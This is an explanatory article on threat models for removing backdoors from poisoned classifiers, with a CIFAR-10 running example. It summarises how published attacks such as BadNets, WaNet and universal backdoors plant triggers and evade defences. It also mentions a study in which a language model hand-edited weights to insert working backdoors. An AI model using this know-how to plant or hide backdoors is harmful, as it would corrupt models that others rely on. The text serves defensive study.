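# Threat models for backdoor defence: cleaning a poisoned classifier with a small clean dataset

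## The problem: a poisoned classifier and a small clean dataset

A backdoor in a machine-learning model is a hidden rule that an attacker plants before the model reaches its user. The model works normally on ordinary inputs, but when an input carries a particular mark, called the trigger, it gives the answer the attacker chose. Backdoor purification means changing a finished model's weights to remove the hidden rule while preserving the model's performance on its intended task. The defender usually has the model, which may come from a contractor or a public repository, and a small set of untampered examples, but does not know the trigger.

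### Classifiers, training and fine-tuning

A classifier is a function that takes an input, such as a photograph, and returns one class from a fixed list. A neural network does this by computing a probability for every class and returning the class with the highest one. These probabilities depend on the network's weights, and an image network may have millions of them. Training is the search for good weights. The trainer usually starts from random values and runs labelled examples through the network. A loss function measures how far the outputs are from the labels, and the trainer adjusts the weights slightly to reduce that distance. These steps are repeated many thousands of times, and none of them checks whether the labels are correct.

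Fine-tuning is the same procedure as training, but it starts from the weights of a network that already works and takes smaller steps, usually on much less data. In *Fine-Pruning*, Liu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2018) fine-tuned the image network AlexNet within an hour, whereas training it from scratch can take more than six days.

### A backdoor made from one pixel

The simplest backdoor needs only a patch on some images and a changed label. Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017) demonstrated this in *BadNets* using MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. They copied randomly chosen training images and added one bright pixel in the bottom right corner, which is always dark in the originals. They gave the copies a false label, for example labelling a 1 as a 5, and trained the network on both the originals and the copies. They repeated this for all 90 ordered pairs of different digits.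 On ordinary digits, the error rate was at most 0.17 percentage points higher than that of a network trained only on the originals, which was 99.5% accurate. On digits with the added pixel, the network failed to give the attacker's label in at most 0.09% of cases.

The user had fixed the architecture, so the attacker in this experiment could not add a second network to detect the pixel. The attacker instead fitted the pixel detector into the same weights as the digit recogniser.

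Gu and colleagues then trained a detector for American street signs to classify a stop sign with a yellow square on it as a speed-limit sign. They stuck a Post-it note on a real stop sign near their office and photographed it, and the detector classified it as a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence. A user who had tested this detector on a private set of photographs would have found nothing wrong, because none of them would have had the square.

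### Where the setting comes from

*BadNets* describes two ways a user can end up with a backdoored model. In the first, the user sends training data and an architecture to an outside trainer, and accepts the returned weights if they reach an agreed accuracy on held-out validation images. In the second, the user downloads a trained model and adapts it to a new task. In both cases the user tests only the model's accuracy, and a backdoored model passes that test.

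Liu and colleagues also assumed an untrusted trainer, but used the validation images for a second purpose, to repair the network. Their defender runs these images, which the attacker has never seen, through the network, deletes neurons that stay inactive, and fine-tunes the rest. On a network that recognises spoken digits, the attack worked 77% of the time before the defence, 43.5% after fine-tuning alone and 2% after both steps. Accuracy on clean recordings fell from 99.0% to 98.8%.

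This defender still had the full training set, having sent it to the trainer, but had limited computing power, which made retraining difficult. Later work mostly assumes that somebody else trained the model on examples the defender does not have. That is a harder position, because more computing time does not supply the missing examples.

### The formal setting

Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2023) state this later version compactly in *Shared Adversarial Unlearning*. A classifier $h_\theta$ with weights $\theta$ assigns every input $x$ to one of $K \geq 2$ classes. A function $g(x, \Delta)$ applies the trigger $\Delta$ to an input. It might overwrite a few pixels with a patch, blend in a faint picture or warp the whole image. The attacker wants the classifier to assign every triggered input to the target class $\hat{y}$. The basic case has one trigger and one target, but there can be several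 of each.

The attacker produces poisoned weights $\theta_{bd}$ by tampering with the training data, the training process or both. The defender receives these weights, can read and change them, and holds a clean set $\mathcal{D}_{cl}$ of $N$ correctly labelled, trigger-free examples $(x_i, y_i)$. The defender knows neither $\Delta$ nor $\hat{y}$.

Two quantities describe how bad a classifier is. The classification risk is the share of clean examples it gets wrong:

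$$\mathcal{R}_{cl}(h_\theta) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbb{I}\big(h_\theta(x_i) \neq y_i\big)$$

The symbol $\mathbb{I}$ equals 1 when the statement in brackets is true and 0 otherwise. For the backdoor risk, let $\mathcal{D}_{-\hat{y}}$ be the part of the clean set whose true class is not the target. The backdoor risk is the share of these examples that the trigger sends to the target class:

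$$\mathcal{R}_{bd}(h_\theta) = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{D}_{-\hat{y}}|}\sum_{(x_i,y_i) \in \mathcal{D}_{-\hat{y}}} \mathbb{I}\big(h_\theta(g(x_i,\Delta)) = \hat{y}\big)$$

Purification then means finding weights that make a weighted sum of the two small:

$$\min_\theta \; \mathcal{R}_{cl}(h_\theta) + \lambda\, \mathcal{R}_{bd}(h_\theta)$$

The number $\lambda$ sets how much clean performance the defender will give up to weaken the backdoor.

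Researchers measure the same two quantities on separate test images and report them under other names. Clean accuracy is the share of ordinary test inputs that the model classifies correctly, or one minus the classification risk. The attack success rate (ASR) is the share of triggered test inputs from outside the target class that the model assigns to the target class. Measuring the ASR requires the trigger, which researchers have because they plant the backdoor themselves.

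### A running example

Suppose a company obtains an image classifier that an outside supplier trained on CIFAR-10. This public dataset contains small colour pictures in 10 classes, such as airplanes, cats and trucks, with 50,000 images for training and 10,000 for testing. An attacker altered 5,000 of the training images, a poisoning rate of 10%, by putting a white square in the corner of each and changing its label to "airplane". The company has 2,500 clean images, equal in number to 5% of the training set. If the classes are equally common, 250 of these show airplanes and the other 2,250 make up $\mathcal{D}_{-\hat{y}}$.

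Wei and colleagues ran experiments in these proportions. Their poisoned model had a clean accuracy of 91.32% and an ASR of 95.03%, so the square made the model classify about 8,550 of the 9,000 test images that are not airplanes as airplanes. *BackdoorBench* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2024), a large comparison of attacks and defences, reports an accuracy of 93.65% for the same type of network trained without poison. The gap of about two points would not warn the company, because it has no clean twin to compare with, meaning a model from the same training recipe without effective poison, and an accuracy of 91% on its own gives no cause for alarm.

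To make the arithmetic easier to follow, the table below compares the poisoned model with a purified version of it on eight images. The predictions are invented, and the target class is "airplane".

| True class | Poisoned model, plain image | Poisoned model, with trigger | Purified model, plain image | Purified model, with trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| airplane | airplane | airplane | airplane | airplane |
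| airplane | airplane | airplane | airplane | airplane |
| cat | cat | airplane | cat | cat |
| dog | dog | airplane | cat | cat |
| ship | ship | airplane | ship | airplane |
| truck | truck | airplane | truck | automobile |
| frog | frog | airplane | frog | frog |
| horse | deer | deer | deer | deer |

The poisoned model gets one of the eight plain images wrong (the horse), so its classification risk is 1/8, or 0.125. Six of the images are not airplanes, and the model classifies five of them as airplanes when the trigger is added, so its backdoor risk is 5/6, or about 0.83. The purified model also mistakes the dog for a cat, which raises its classification risk to 2/8, or 0.25. Of those six images, it classifies only the ship as an airplane when the trigger is added, so its backdoor risk is 1/6, or about 0.17.

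With $\lambda = 1$, the poisoned model scores 0.96 and the purified model 0.42, where lower is better. With $\lambda = 0.1$, the poisoned model scores 0.21 and the purified model 0.27. The two models tie at $\lambda = 0.1875$, so a defender who gives the backdoor less weight than this will prefer the poisoned model.

The purified model misclassifies the truck with the trigger as an automobile, but neither risk includes this error. Wu and colleagues measure such errors with robust accuracy, the share of triggered inputs that the model assigns to their true class. When Wei and colleagues used fine-pruning against one attack whose trigger differs from image to image, the ASR fell to 0.04%, but the model classified only 44.54% of the triggered images correctly. Benchmarks also combine several of these metrics into composite scores.

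### Why airplanes do not count towards the ASR

A model that classifies a triggered airplane as an airplane is correct, whether or not it has a backdoor. Counting that answer as a success for the attacker would inflate the score of every good model. In the table, the purified model's backdoor risk would rise from 1/6 to 3/8, and a flawless classifier would score 2/8. A flawless classifier would have an ASR of 10% on the full test set, and 50% if there were only two equally common classes.

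Published definitions of the attack success rate (ASR) do not always specify whether target-class samples are excluded. *The Perils of Learning From Unlabeled Data* (2022) explicitly restricts the ASR to test data from non-target classes. The definition in *BackdoorBench* mentions only poisoned samples and the target class, though Wei and colleagues note that the benchmark's calculation excludes target-class samples. Readers comparing ASRs across papers should check this first, especially when there are few classes.

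### Why the defender cannot simply minimise the objective

The first term of the objective is easy to handle because the defender has the clean images and their labels. The count of errors provides no useful gradient for training, but the defender can replace it with a smooth loss function. Minimising that loss alone is ordinary fine-tuning.

The defender cannot compute the second term, because every entry requires running $g(x_i, \Delta)$, an image with the trigger on it, through the network, and the defender doesn't know $\Delta$. The company can see only the plain-image columns of the table, and the poisoned model is the better of the two on those columns.

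Dropping the second term does not solve the problem either, because a poisoned model already does well on the first term. In one case Wu and colleagues examined, with a 5% poisoning rate, the poisoned model classified 99% of the clean fine-tuning images correctly before the defence began, which left very little error to drive changes in the weights.

A defender who knew the trigger could remove the backdoor by adding the trigger to the clean images, keeping their true labels and fine-tuning the classifier on them. Min, Qin and colleagues (2024) call this procedure exact purification in *Uncovering, Explaining, and Mitigating the Superficial Safety of Backdoor Defense*. They use it as a reference point but call it impractical, because the defender doesn't know the trigger. Some practical defences try to reconstruct the trigger, while others change the weights in ways that tend to damage backdoors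 whatever the trigger is. Wei and colleagues minimise an upper bound on the backdoor risk that the defender can approximate without the trigger.

Not knowing the target class matters much less than not knowing the trigger. A defender with ten classes can try all ten, but has no comparable list of possible triggers. Wei and colleagues skip this search and use the whole clean set in place of $\mathcal{D}_{-\hat{y}}$, arguing that a trigger does no harm on an image that already belongs to the target class.

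### Why the clean set has to be small

If the company had 50,000 clean images, it could delete the supplier's model and train its own. Purification is needed only because the defender cannot rebuild what the poisoned model has learned. For this reason, the 2023 formulation specifies that the clean set is too small to train a new model from scratch. *Revisiting the Auxiliary Data in Backdoor Purification* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2025) repeats this condition and allows the images to come from a filtered portion of the original training data, data the trainer held back, or outside sources.

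Neither paper gives a number for "too small", but there is evidence that the dataset in the running example qualifies. In *Neural Attention Distillation* (2021), five networks trained from scratch on 5% of CIFAR-10 reached accuracies between 61.21% and 64.53%, while the poisoned model in the same comparison had 85.65%. The company would lose more than 20 points of accuracy by starting again, which is a good reason to attempt a repair. Whether a dataset is too small also depends on the accuracy the user needs. Someone who finds 64% acceptable can discard the poisoned model and train a new one, so they have no purification problem.

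### Two classes: malware

Malware detection is the case $K = 2$. *PBP* (Nguyen, Tran and colleagues, 2024) studies classifiers that label a program file 0 for benign or 1 for malicious. The attacker wants malware to pass, so the target class is always "benign", and the defender knows this without seeing any attack. The defender still doesn't know the trigger, which here is a particular combination of values in the file's features. The set $\mathcal{D}_{-\hat{y}}$ is the malware in the clean set. Having only two classes also removes the problem of the truck, because if the model no longer labels a triggered piece of malware benign, it labels it malicious, which is correct.

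Some attackers want to protect only their own malware. In one of the two attacks that Nguyen and colleagues test, the trigger works only for the Kuguo malware family, which accounts for 2,845 of the 14,775 malware samples in their Android dataset. A backdoor that always worked on Kuguo would show a risk of only about 19% when averaged over all the malware. The backdoor risk is therefore informative only if it is averaged over the inputs that the attacker cares about.

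*PBP* also defines purification a little differently. In the notation above, with $\mathcal{L}$ for the loss, the purified weights must satisfy two conditions on average:

$$\mathbb{E}\,\mathcal{L}\big(h_\theta(x),\, y\big) \leq \epsilon_c \qquad \text{and} \qquad \mathbb{E}\,\mathcal{L}\big(h_\theta(g(x,\Delta)),\, \hat{y}\big) \geq \epsilon_{bd}$$

The first condition keeps the loss on clean data below a small threshold $\epsilon_c$. The second keeps the model's outputs on triggered data at least $\epsilon_{bd}$ away from the attacker's target. With a weighted sum, a large gain in clean accuracy can offset the penalty for a backdoor that still works. Separate thresholds prevent this, which suits a setting where one piece of missed malware can do serious damage. However, the definition does not set values for the thresholds, and checking the second condition again requires the trigger.

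The malware experiments also show that a model can have a high ASR without a backdoor. In the other attack, which works for all malware families, the attacker builds the trigger from feature values that already push a classifier towards "benign". A clean model can therefore misclassify up to 90% of the malware carrying this trigger, whereas its ASR with the Kuguo trigger is 0.01%.

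## Stating what the attacker can do

A defence that removes a backdoor planted with a few altered photographs may fail against an attacker who ran the whole training process. A threat model therefore has to state how the attacker gained access, whether they changed labels, what trigger and targets they chose, how much data they altered, whether they know the defence, and what they can still do once the cleaned model is in use.

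The common labels white-box, grey-box and black-box are too coarse for stating what an attacker can do. *SoK* (Abad, Krček and colleagues, 2025), a review of 183 defence papers, calls an attacker white-box if they have full access to the model, its training and its data, black-box if they can act only from outside, and grey-box in every other case. Grey-box therefore covers both an attacker who alters a few training images and one who edits a finished model without ever seeing the training data.

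Five attacks serve as examples below. The entries for BadNets, Blended, WaNet and SIG follow the classification by Wu and colleagues. The fifth, the universal backdoor, comes from *Universal Backdoor Attacks* (Schneider, Lukas and Kerschbaum, 2023).

| Attack | Point of entry | Labels | Trigger | Target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | training data | changed | a small patch, the same on every image | usually one class |
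| Blended | training data | changed | a fixed picture mixed faintly into the whole image | usually one class |
| WaNet | control of training | changed | a slight warp of the whole image | usually one class |
| SIG | training data | left correct | a faint signal spread over the whole image | one class |
| Universal backdoor | training data | changed | a pattern that differs for each target | any class the attacker picks |

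Papers can test the same named attack but give the attacker different powers. In *Towards Stable Backdoor Purification through Feature Shift Tuning*, Min, Qin and colleagues (2023) run WaNet with an attacker who can alter only the training data and who changes the labels. In *Pick your Poison*, Lukas and Kerschbaum (2023) group WaNet with the attacks that leave labels correct. With about 500 altered CIFAR-10 images and no defence, WaNet has an attack success rate (ASR) of 70% in the first paper and 29% in the second.

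### Points of entry

Some attackers can supply training data but cannot modify the model directly. In the threat model of Schneider and colleagues, the attacker can alter images and labels in a dataset scraped from the web, which the victim then trains on. The attacker cannot see the victim's model but can practise on a similar public one. *IU* (2026) makes the same assumptions for universal backdoors with imperceptible triggers.

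An attacker who can only poison the training data influences what the model learns but not how the weights encode it. Lukas and Kerschbaum based a repair method on this difference. They assumed that a clean set of weights lies close to the poisoned weights, and searched for it. With 500 clean images, or 1% of CIFAR-10's training set, they reduced the attack success rate of six data-poisoning attacks to 4% or less, while accuracy fell by at most two points.

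They then gave the attacker control of training and designed a backdoor that breaks this assumption. The repair failed even with clean data equal to 5% of the training set, as in the running example, leaving the ASR at 75% or more.

An attacker can also edit the weights of a finished model. Hong, Carlini and Kurakin (2021) did this without the training data in *Handcrafted Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, and reached an ASR of at least 96% on four datasets while losing about three points of accuracy. Many existing defences failed because their designers had assumed that the attacker poisons the training data. This attack has no poisoning rate, so a defence that works only above or below a certain rate offers no assurance against it.

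Editing weights by hand takes skill, but an attacker without that skill may be able to have a language model do it. In *Can LLMs Write Backdoors?* (2026), the general-purpose model GPT-6 Astra edited the weights of several models without using any task data or running them, and the trigger worked every time in the tests. The experiment does not show how often a new request would succeed.

Both of these stronger attackers can also plant some backdoors that provably escape a defender who can read every weight. Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026), in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, prove this for an attacker who controls training, and *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (2026) proves it for one who edits the weights.

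*Architectural Backdoors in Deep Learning* (2025), a survey, adds the network's structure to the attacker's points of entry. A backdoor built into the structure survives even if the defender retrains all the weights. Purification changes only weights, so the defender has to rule this attack out by other means, such as loading the supplier's weights into a trusted copy of a standard architecture.

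### Changed or correct labels

In a dirty-label attack, the attacker adds the trigger to an image and changes its label to the target class. In a clean-label attack, the attacker alters only images that already belong to the target class, so a person checking the dataset would see that their labels are correct.

An attacker who keeps the labels correct has to poison more images. In one comparison by Lukas and Kerschbaum, five dirty-label images gave a patch trigger an ASR of 69% on CIFAR-10, while a clean-label version needed 750 images to reach 60%. The size of the target class also limits how many images a clean-label attacker can poison. CIFAR-10 has 5,000 training images of airplanes, so the attacker would have to alter all of them to match the running example's 10% poisoning rate.

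Some papers give the poisoning rate of a clean-label attack as a share of the target class. In *Mitigating Backdoors via Decoy Shortcuts and Knowledge Decoupling* (2026), a rate of 50% for SIG means half the target class, which would be 5% of a dataset with ten equal classes.

A company that receives only the finished model cannot inspect the labels, so the distinction between clean-label and other backdoors matters to it only if clean-label ones are harder to remove. The evidence on this is mixed. Min and colleagues tried a fine-tuning method that replaces the network's last layer with random weights and trains the rest. At a 1% poisoning rate, this left the label-consistent attack with an attack success rate (ASR) of 65%, but reduced the ASR of SIG, another clean-label attack, to under 2%.

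### The shape of the trigger

A trigger can be the same for every input or depend on the input, and it can occupy a small area or the whole image. Abad and colleagues call any trigger that differs from image to image "dynamic", whereas Wu and colleagues treat "dynamic" and "sample-specific" as separate properties. They list WaNet as sample-specific but static because the pixels it changes depend on the image, while the warp is the same each time.

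The choice matters most to defences that try to reconstruct the trigger, because many of them look for one fixed pattern. Lukas and Kerschbaum tested Neural Cleanse, a well-known example, with 500 clean images. It reduced the ASR of BadNets from 100% to 13%, but that of a stealthier variant of Blended only from 94% to 72%, and that of their weak version of WaNet from 29% to 28%.

They also built an improved search for a fixed pattern and expected complex triggers to evade it. The search still detected models backdoored with WaNet somewhat better than chance, scoring 0.65 where guessing scores 0.5. A defender may therefore find signs of a backdoor without recovering the trigger well enough to remove the backdoor.

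### One target or many

The formal setting has one target class $\hat{y}$. *DeBackdoor* (2025) lists two alternatives: one-to-one attacks, where the trigger causes inputs from a single source class to be classified as a single target class, and all-to-all attacks, where the target depends on the input's true class. With a universal backdoor, the attacker picks the target when using the model by choosing the matching trigger.

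Schneider and colleagues poisoned 2,000 images of ImageNet-1K, two for each of its 1,000 classes. This was 0.16% of the data, yet with a patch trigger the ASR averaged 80.1% across all classes. The triggers for similar classes share features, so learning one helps the model learn others. In another experiment, they poisoned a single image for each of 100 classes. Poisoning the other 900 classes more heavily raised the ASR on those 100 from almost nothing to over 70%. Checking only the images of a sensitive class would therefore not protect it.

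An attack that targets every class defeats defences that look for one class that behaves oddly. Four defences with 1% of the training data lowered the attack success rate (ASR) by at most ten percentage points, and removing the backdoor completely by fine-tuning took about 40% of the training data. With many targets there is no single $\mathcal{D}_{-\hat{y}}$, so the defender has to compute the ASR for each target and average the results.

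Zhu, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Class-Conditional Neural Polarizer*, point out that defenders often cannot tell whether an attack has one target class, is all-to-all, or uses several triggers with several targets. A single target class is therefore an assumption about the attacker, and anyone proposing a defence that relies on it should state it.

### Why fewer poisoned images can be harder to remove

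A model may learn a backdoor as well at a low poisoning rate as at a high one. In Lukas and Kerschbaum's experiments on CIFAR-10, BadNets reached an attack success rate of 99% with only 20 poisoned images.

Min and colleagues fine-tuned CIFAR-10 models poisoned at rates from 0.5% to 20%. Fine-tuning worked against BadNets, Blended and SSBA (whose trigger differs between images) at 10% and 20%, but failed at 5% and below. At 1%, it lowered the attack success rate of BadNets from 100% to 99.83% and that of Blended from 98.12% to 82.36%.

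Their explanation concerns the network's features, the numbers that the earlier layers compute for an image and the last layer uses to choose a class. In a model poisoned with Blended at 10%, the triggered images formed a cluster separate from real images of the target class, airplane, so adjusting the last layer was enough to stop the model from assigning them to that class. At 1%, the triggered images lay among the real images of that class. Fine-tuning on clean airplanes trains the last layer to keep classifying that region as "airplane", including the triggered images in it.

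Min and colleagues tested this by using the method with the random last layer to force the features to move. Across four attacks at poisoning rates of 1% and 0.5%, the average ASR fell from 89.94% to 15.11%, compared with 74.36% after ordinary fine-tuning. This result is better evidence for their account than the plots alone.

Wu and colleagues offer another reason. The poisoned model mentioned earlier, which made almost no errors for fine-tuning to correct, came from the label-consistent attack at a 5% rate. At 10%, the model classified only 92% of the fine-tuning images correctly, so fine-tuning changed the weights more. This may not hold for dirty-label attacks. On CIFAR-10, a 10% clean-label rate means every training image of the target class carried the trigger, so the model may have lost accuracy only because it never saw a clean example of that class.

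Some evidence, however, suggests that poisoning more data makes a backdoor harder to remove. Removing a BadNets backdoor with Lukas and Kerschbaum's repair method lowered accuracy by about one point when the attacker had poisoned 10 images, and by nearly two when the attacker had poisoned 2,000. *Injection, Attack and Erasure* (2025) also reports that higher poisoning rates made a backdoor harder to unlearn, although in that paper the unlearning is done by the attacker, who knows the trigger.

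The results on BadNets conflict less than they seem to. On CIFAR-10, 10 to 2,000 poisoned images correspond to poisoning rates of 0.02% to 4%, all within the range where Min and colleagues saw ordinary fine-tuning fail. Wu and colleagues tested rates from 0.1% to 10% and found that the ASR after fine-tuning first rises with the rate and then drops sharply, so fine-tuning works worst at intermediate rates. At very low rates the model may barely learn the backdoor, and at high rates the backdoor is distinct from the clean features.

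Other defences behave differently. Abad and colleagues found that I-BAU, which fine-tunes the model against simulated triggers, left an average ASR of 25% to 26% on the harder dataset CIFAR-100 at every poisoning rate from 0.5% to 20%. A defender should therefore test a range of rates. The running example's 10% is a favourable case for ordinary fine-tuning, and an attacker who altered 500 images instead of 5,000 could leave the company worse off.

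### When to assume an adaptive attacker

An adaptive attacker knows the defence and designs the backdoor to survive it. It makes sense to assume such an attacker because anyone can read a published defence. About 80% of the papers reviewed by Abad and colleagues come with source code, so an attacker can also run the defence before releasing the poison. Yet only about 58% of the reviewed papers consider an adaptive attacker.

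An attacker who knows the defence may still lack the access needed to defeat it. Lukas and Kerschbaum tested their own repair method against two adaptive attackers, one who could only supply data and one who controlled training. The first kept an attack success rate of at least 35%, but the backdoor was easy to detect. The second kept at least 75%, and the backdoor was harder to detect. Hong and colleagues argue that no complete defence can exist against an attacker who edits weights, because the attacker can adapt the edit to any known defence. They support this with an analogy to malicious code in software and don't prove it.

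The threat model should also state what the attacker knows about the defence. *Plato's Form* (2026), on purifying language models, tests one attacker who knows only the defence method and another who also has the private values the defender computed for it. When the attacker made the backdoor signal 1.5 times as strong to help it survive, clean accuracy fell to 48.3%, so the attacker had to use a milder version.

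An attack called adaptive may have been designed against a different defence from the one being tested. Min and colleagues tested their final method against a version of Blended that keeps triggered and clean features close together, and the ASR fell from 83.03% to 1.37%. Other researchers had designed that attack against defences that rely on those features being separate. The test is demanding, but it does not show what an attacker could do after studying Min and colleagues' method.

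It is fair to assume that a data supplier knows every method published before they released the data and can practise the attack on their own models. There is no need to assume that they know which clean images the defender holds or the random choices made in training and purification. If the suspect is the model supplier, the threat model should also include control of training.

### What the attacker can do after purification

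The weakest attacker can only submit inputs, for example by sticking a note on a stop sign, but can still change the trigger. Wu and colleagues found that a model trained on CIFAR-10 with a patch in one top corner could also respond to the patch in the other top corner, and that stronger versions of the Blended and SIG triggers often worked better than those used in training. Testing a purified model only with the original trigger can therefore understate the risk.

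An attacker who can query the model freely can keep adjusting the trigger until one works. As with the malware classifiers, success would not prove that a backdoor remains. Lukas and Kerschbaum found patterns that sent almost any image to a class that nobody had backdoored. Attacking a clean twin with the same number of queries would show how well the attack works without a backdoor.

Some attackers can also influence later training. Abad and colleagues describe an outsider who puts stickers on stop signs, hoping that photographs of them will end up in a training set. If a company keeps updating its classifier with users' pictures, this attacker can plant a new backdoor after the old one is removed.

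### The attacker in the running example

The company must first decide whether it trusts its supplier. A dishonest supplier would have the powers *DeBackdoor* assumes: full control of the architecture, weights and training, and any method of inserting the backdoor. The statement below assumes the supplier is honest but trained on data that someone else had altered.

The attacker altered part of the training data but did not control the training, the architecture or the finished weights. They could change both images and labels. They altered 5,000 images, but the defence should also work if they altered as few as 250 (0.5%). The trigger is a white square in a fixed place, and the only target class is "airplane". The attacker knows the published purification methods and can test attacks against them, but has never had access to the company's 2,500 clean images and does not know its random choices.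 After purification they can submit images with the original trigger or a stronger or displaced version of it. They cannot query the model at will or contribute to later training data. The statement does not cover a dishonest supplier.

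## Stating what the defender has and knows

A defender can use a method only if they have the access, data and knowledge it requires. Papers usually list the access and data, but often leave out the knowledge used to choose the method's settings. The checklist below covers all three.

| If the defender lacks | These methods drop out | These remain |
|---|---|---|
| permission to change the weights | all purification | filtering or cleaning the inputs |
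| the original training data | filtering that data, or training on it safely | purification |
| clean examples | fine-tuning and most pruning | a few data-free repairs |
| extra clean models | methods that borrow from a trusted model | methods that use only the received model |
| computing power | slow searches and large-scale clustering | fine-tuning and simple pruning |
| the trigger | exact purification | reconstructing the trigger, or working without it |
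| the target class | methods that steer away from one named class | inferring the class, or trying them all |
| the poisoning rate | settings that suit only one rate | settings that hold over a range |
| certainty that there is a backdoor | repairs that badly damage a clean model | cheap repairs, or repairs that follow a detection test |

### Access to the model

Purification needs white-box access and permission to change the weights. A company that only sends images to an online classifier and receives labels has neither. It can still clean the images before the model processes them. TRIM, the method in *Beyond Small Patches* (2026), detects and removes triggers using only the model's outputs, without training data or clean examples. The backdoor stays in the model, so TRIM protects the company only while every image passes through it first.

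Some methods for cleaning inputs need more than the model's outputs. *SemPurify* (2026) criticises BDFirewall, an earlier method, for needing clean images to set its detection thresholds, because a defender who can only query the model may have none.

The usual labels for access are as unreliable for defenders as for attackers. Abad and colleagues give having the weights but not the training data as an example of grey-box access, while *Beyond Small Patches* counts full access to the weights as white-box. The company in the running example fits both descriptions.

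### The original training data

Many defences act during training. *Anti-Backdoor Learning* (2021), or ABL, trains a clean model directly on a poisoned dataset, so it needs that dataset and control of training. The defender in *Mitigating Backdoors via Decoy Shortcuts and Knowledge Decoupling* also controls training, but has no clean examples. *SCR* (2026) searches the training set for poisoned images, and its defender also has a small clean set. The company cannot use any of these methods, because the supplier kept the training data.

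Benchmarks do not always separate such methods from purification. *TARE* (Xu, Xu and Zhu, 2026) used BackdoorBench's public results to compute a combined rating of ASR and accuracy for twelve defences. ABL came second on CIFAR-10 at a 10% poisoning rate, so a company choosing from the top of that list could pick a method it cannot run.

A defender without the training data often faces a stronger attacker. *Dummy Backdoor as a Defense* (2026), on language models, describes a defender who trains the model and a defender who receives it. The trainer faces an attacker who can only inject poisoned examples, while the recipient faces one who had both the data and the training algorithm. In the running example, the company receives the model but is assumed to face the weaker attacker, which is reasonable only because the company trusts its supplier.

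### Clean examples, extra models and computing power

The defender uses clean examples to change the weights, and also needs them to choose settings and check that the repair has not ruined the model. *Fusing Pruned and Backdoored Models* (2024) describes a repair that doesn't use clean examples. The method makes the model unlearn random noise and prunes neurons based on the resulting weight changes, which correlate with those seen when a model unlearns poisoned images. It then merges the pruned network with the original to recover accuracy. The paper reports success against every attack tested, but a defender with no clean images could not measure the repaired model's accuracy.

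Some methods need another model that the defender trusts. Abad and colleagues found that this requirement is common and question how realistic it is, because the defender often has to train the extra model from scratch. The company's 2,500 images are too few for that. A large public model is easier to obtain. In *Prototype Guided Backdoor Defense via Activation Space Manipulation*, Amula, Samavedam and colleagues use one called DINOv1 to preserve more clean accuracy, although their method also runs without it. A defender who uses DINOv1 has to trust it too.

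Limited computing power rules out few defences on a small image classifier. In *Adversarial Neuron Pruning Purifies Backdoored Deep Models*, Wu and Wang (2021) timed several repairs with 500 clean CIFAR-10 images. Fine-tuning took about a minute and a half, their own pruning method (ANP) took four minutes and fine-pruning took 24 minutes. However, three of the defences that Abad and colleagues ran did not finish within ten hours. Only about 5% of the papers they reviewed report a running time, so a defender may have to run a defence to find out how long it takes.

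### What 183 papers assume

Abad and colleagues took their 183 papers almost entirely from nine leading security and AI conferences between 2018 and 2025. Nearly 60% of the defences work after training and 33% during it, while few work before training or combine several stages. About 58% of the papers consider an adaptive attacker, with a higher share at security conferences (67%) than at AI conferences (55%).

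The review recommends more work on defences that act before or during training, because a defender who starts afterwards faces an attack that has already succeeded. This is sensible advice for researchers, but it doesn't help someone who has received a finished model. Abad and colleagues acknowledge that people who download pretrained models often cannot get the training data.

For the same reason, they call access to clean training data unrealistic in many real settings. A person who downloads a model from a public repository such as Hugging Face may be unable to obtain any of its training examples. They suggest that defences should instead rely on data that resembles the training set but doesn't come from it.

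They do not object to clean data in general, since all their own threat models give the defender a clean set that played no part in training, which they describe as a standard assumption. Wu and Wang's experiments come close to what they suggest, because the poisoned models trained on 90% of CIFAR-10's training images and the defender's images came from the other 10%. A real defender would find it hard to collect images that match the training data this closely.

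### What the defender does not know

*Removing the Trigger, Not the Backdoor* (2026) warns that even a defender who reconstructs the original trigger can leave other patterns that still activate the same backdoor.

Amula and colleagues tested how much it helps to know the target class. They compared a version of their method that is given the target class with one that treats each class in turn as the target. Averaged over several datasets, the ASR of BadNets after the repair was 0.28% with the target class and 0.32% without it. For a face recogniser whose trigger is a tattoo, both versions brought the ASR below 4%, but accuracy was 86.5% with the target class and 74.3% without it.

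Trying every class also helps against attacks that have no single target. Against an all-to-all version of BadNets, the variant of the defence without a target class reduced the ASR from 85% to 1%, while a variant that relied on a reconstructed trigger left it at 30%. However, trying every class takes time. Amula and colleagues needed about 30 passes through the clean data for the 10 classes of CIFAR-10 and 100 for the 100 classes of CIFAR-100.

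The poisoning rate matters even to defenders who never see the training set, because researchers may have tested a method only at a rate that suits it. When Amula and colleagues ran several earlier defences on the Tiny ImageNet dataset at a rate of 1%, the results fell well short of those the original papers had reported at 10%. The defender doesn't know the type of attack either. An average over many attacks can hide one that the defence fails to remove, and that may be the one the defender faces. *NT-ML* (2025) therefore compares defences by their highest attack success rate across all the attacks tested. The worst results came mostly from two clean-label attacks.

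Finally, the company does not know whether its model has a backdoor. If it has none, any accuracy lost in the repair is lost for no benefit. *Unveiling and Mitigating Backdoor Vulnerabilities based on Unlearning Weight Changes* (2024) reports that most of the defences it tested barely harm a clean model. Xu and colleagues found larger differences between defences. On clean twins of BadNets models, fine-tuning lowered accuracy by 0.13 points and I-BAU by 5.70. ABL destroyed 41 of 50 clean twins across several attacks.

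A method can limit this damage by testing for a backdoor first. Neural Cleanse searches for a trigger and repairs the model only if it finds a suspicious one. In experiments by Xu and colleagues, poisoned models lost 0.78 points after the repair, while their clean twins lost 3.40 when forced through the same repair. Their explanation is that a clean model contains no real trigger, so the search produces a large, diffuse pattern, and training the model to ignore that pattern does more harm. The detector also wrongly flagged 4 of the 14 clean twins.

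### Settings that depend on the ASR

A method can meet every requirement in the checklist and still use knowledge that no defender has. Most methods have settings, such as the size of each fine-tuning step or the number of neurons to delete. Researchers can try several values and keep the one with the lowest ASR, but the company cannot measure ASR without the trigger.

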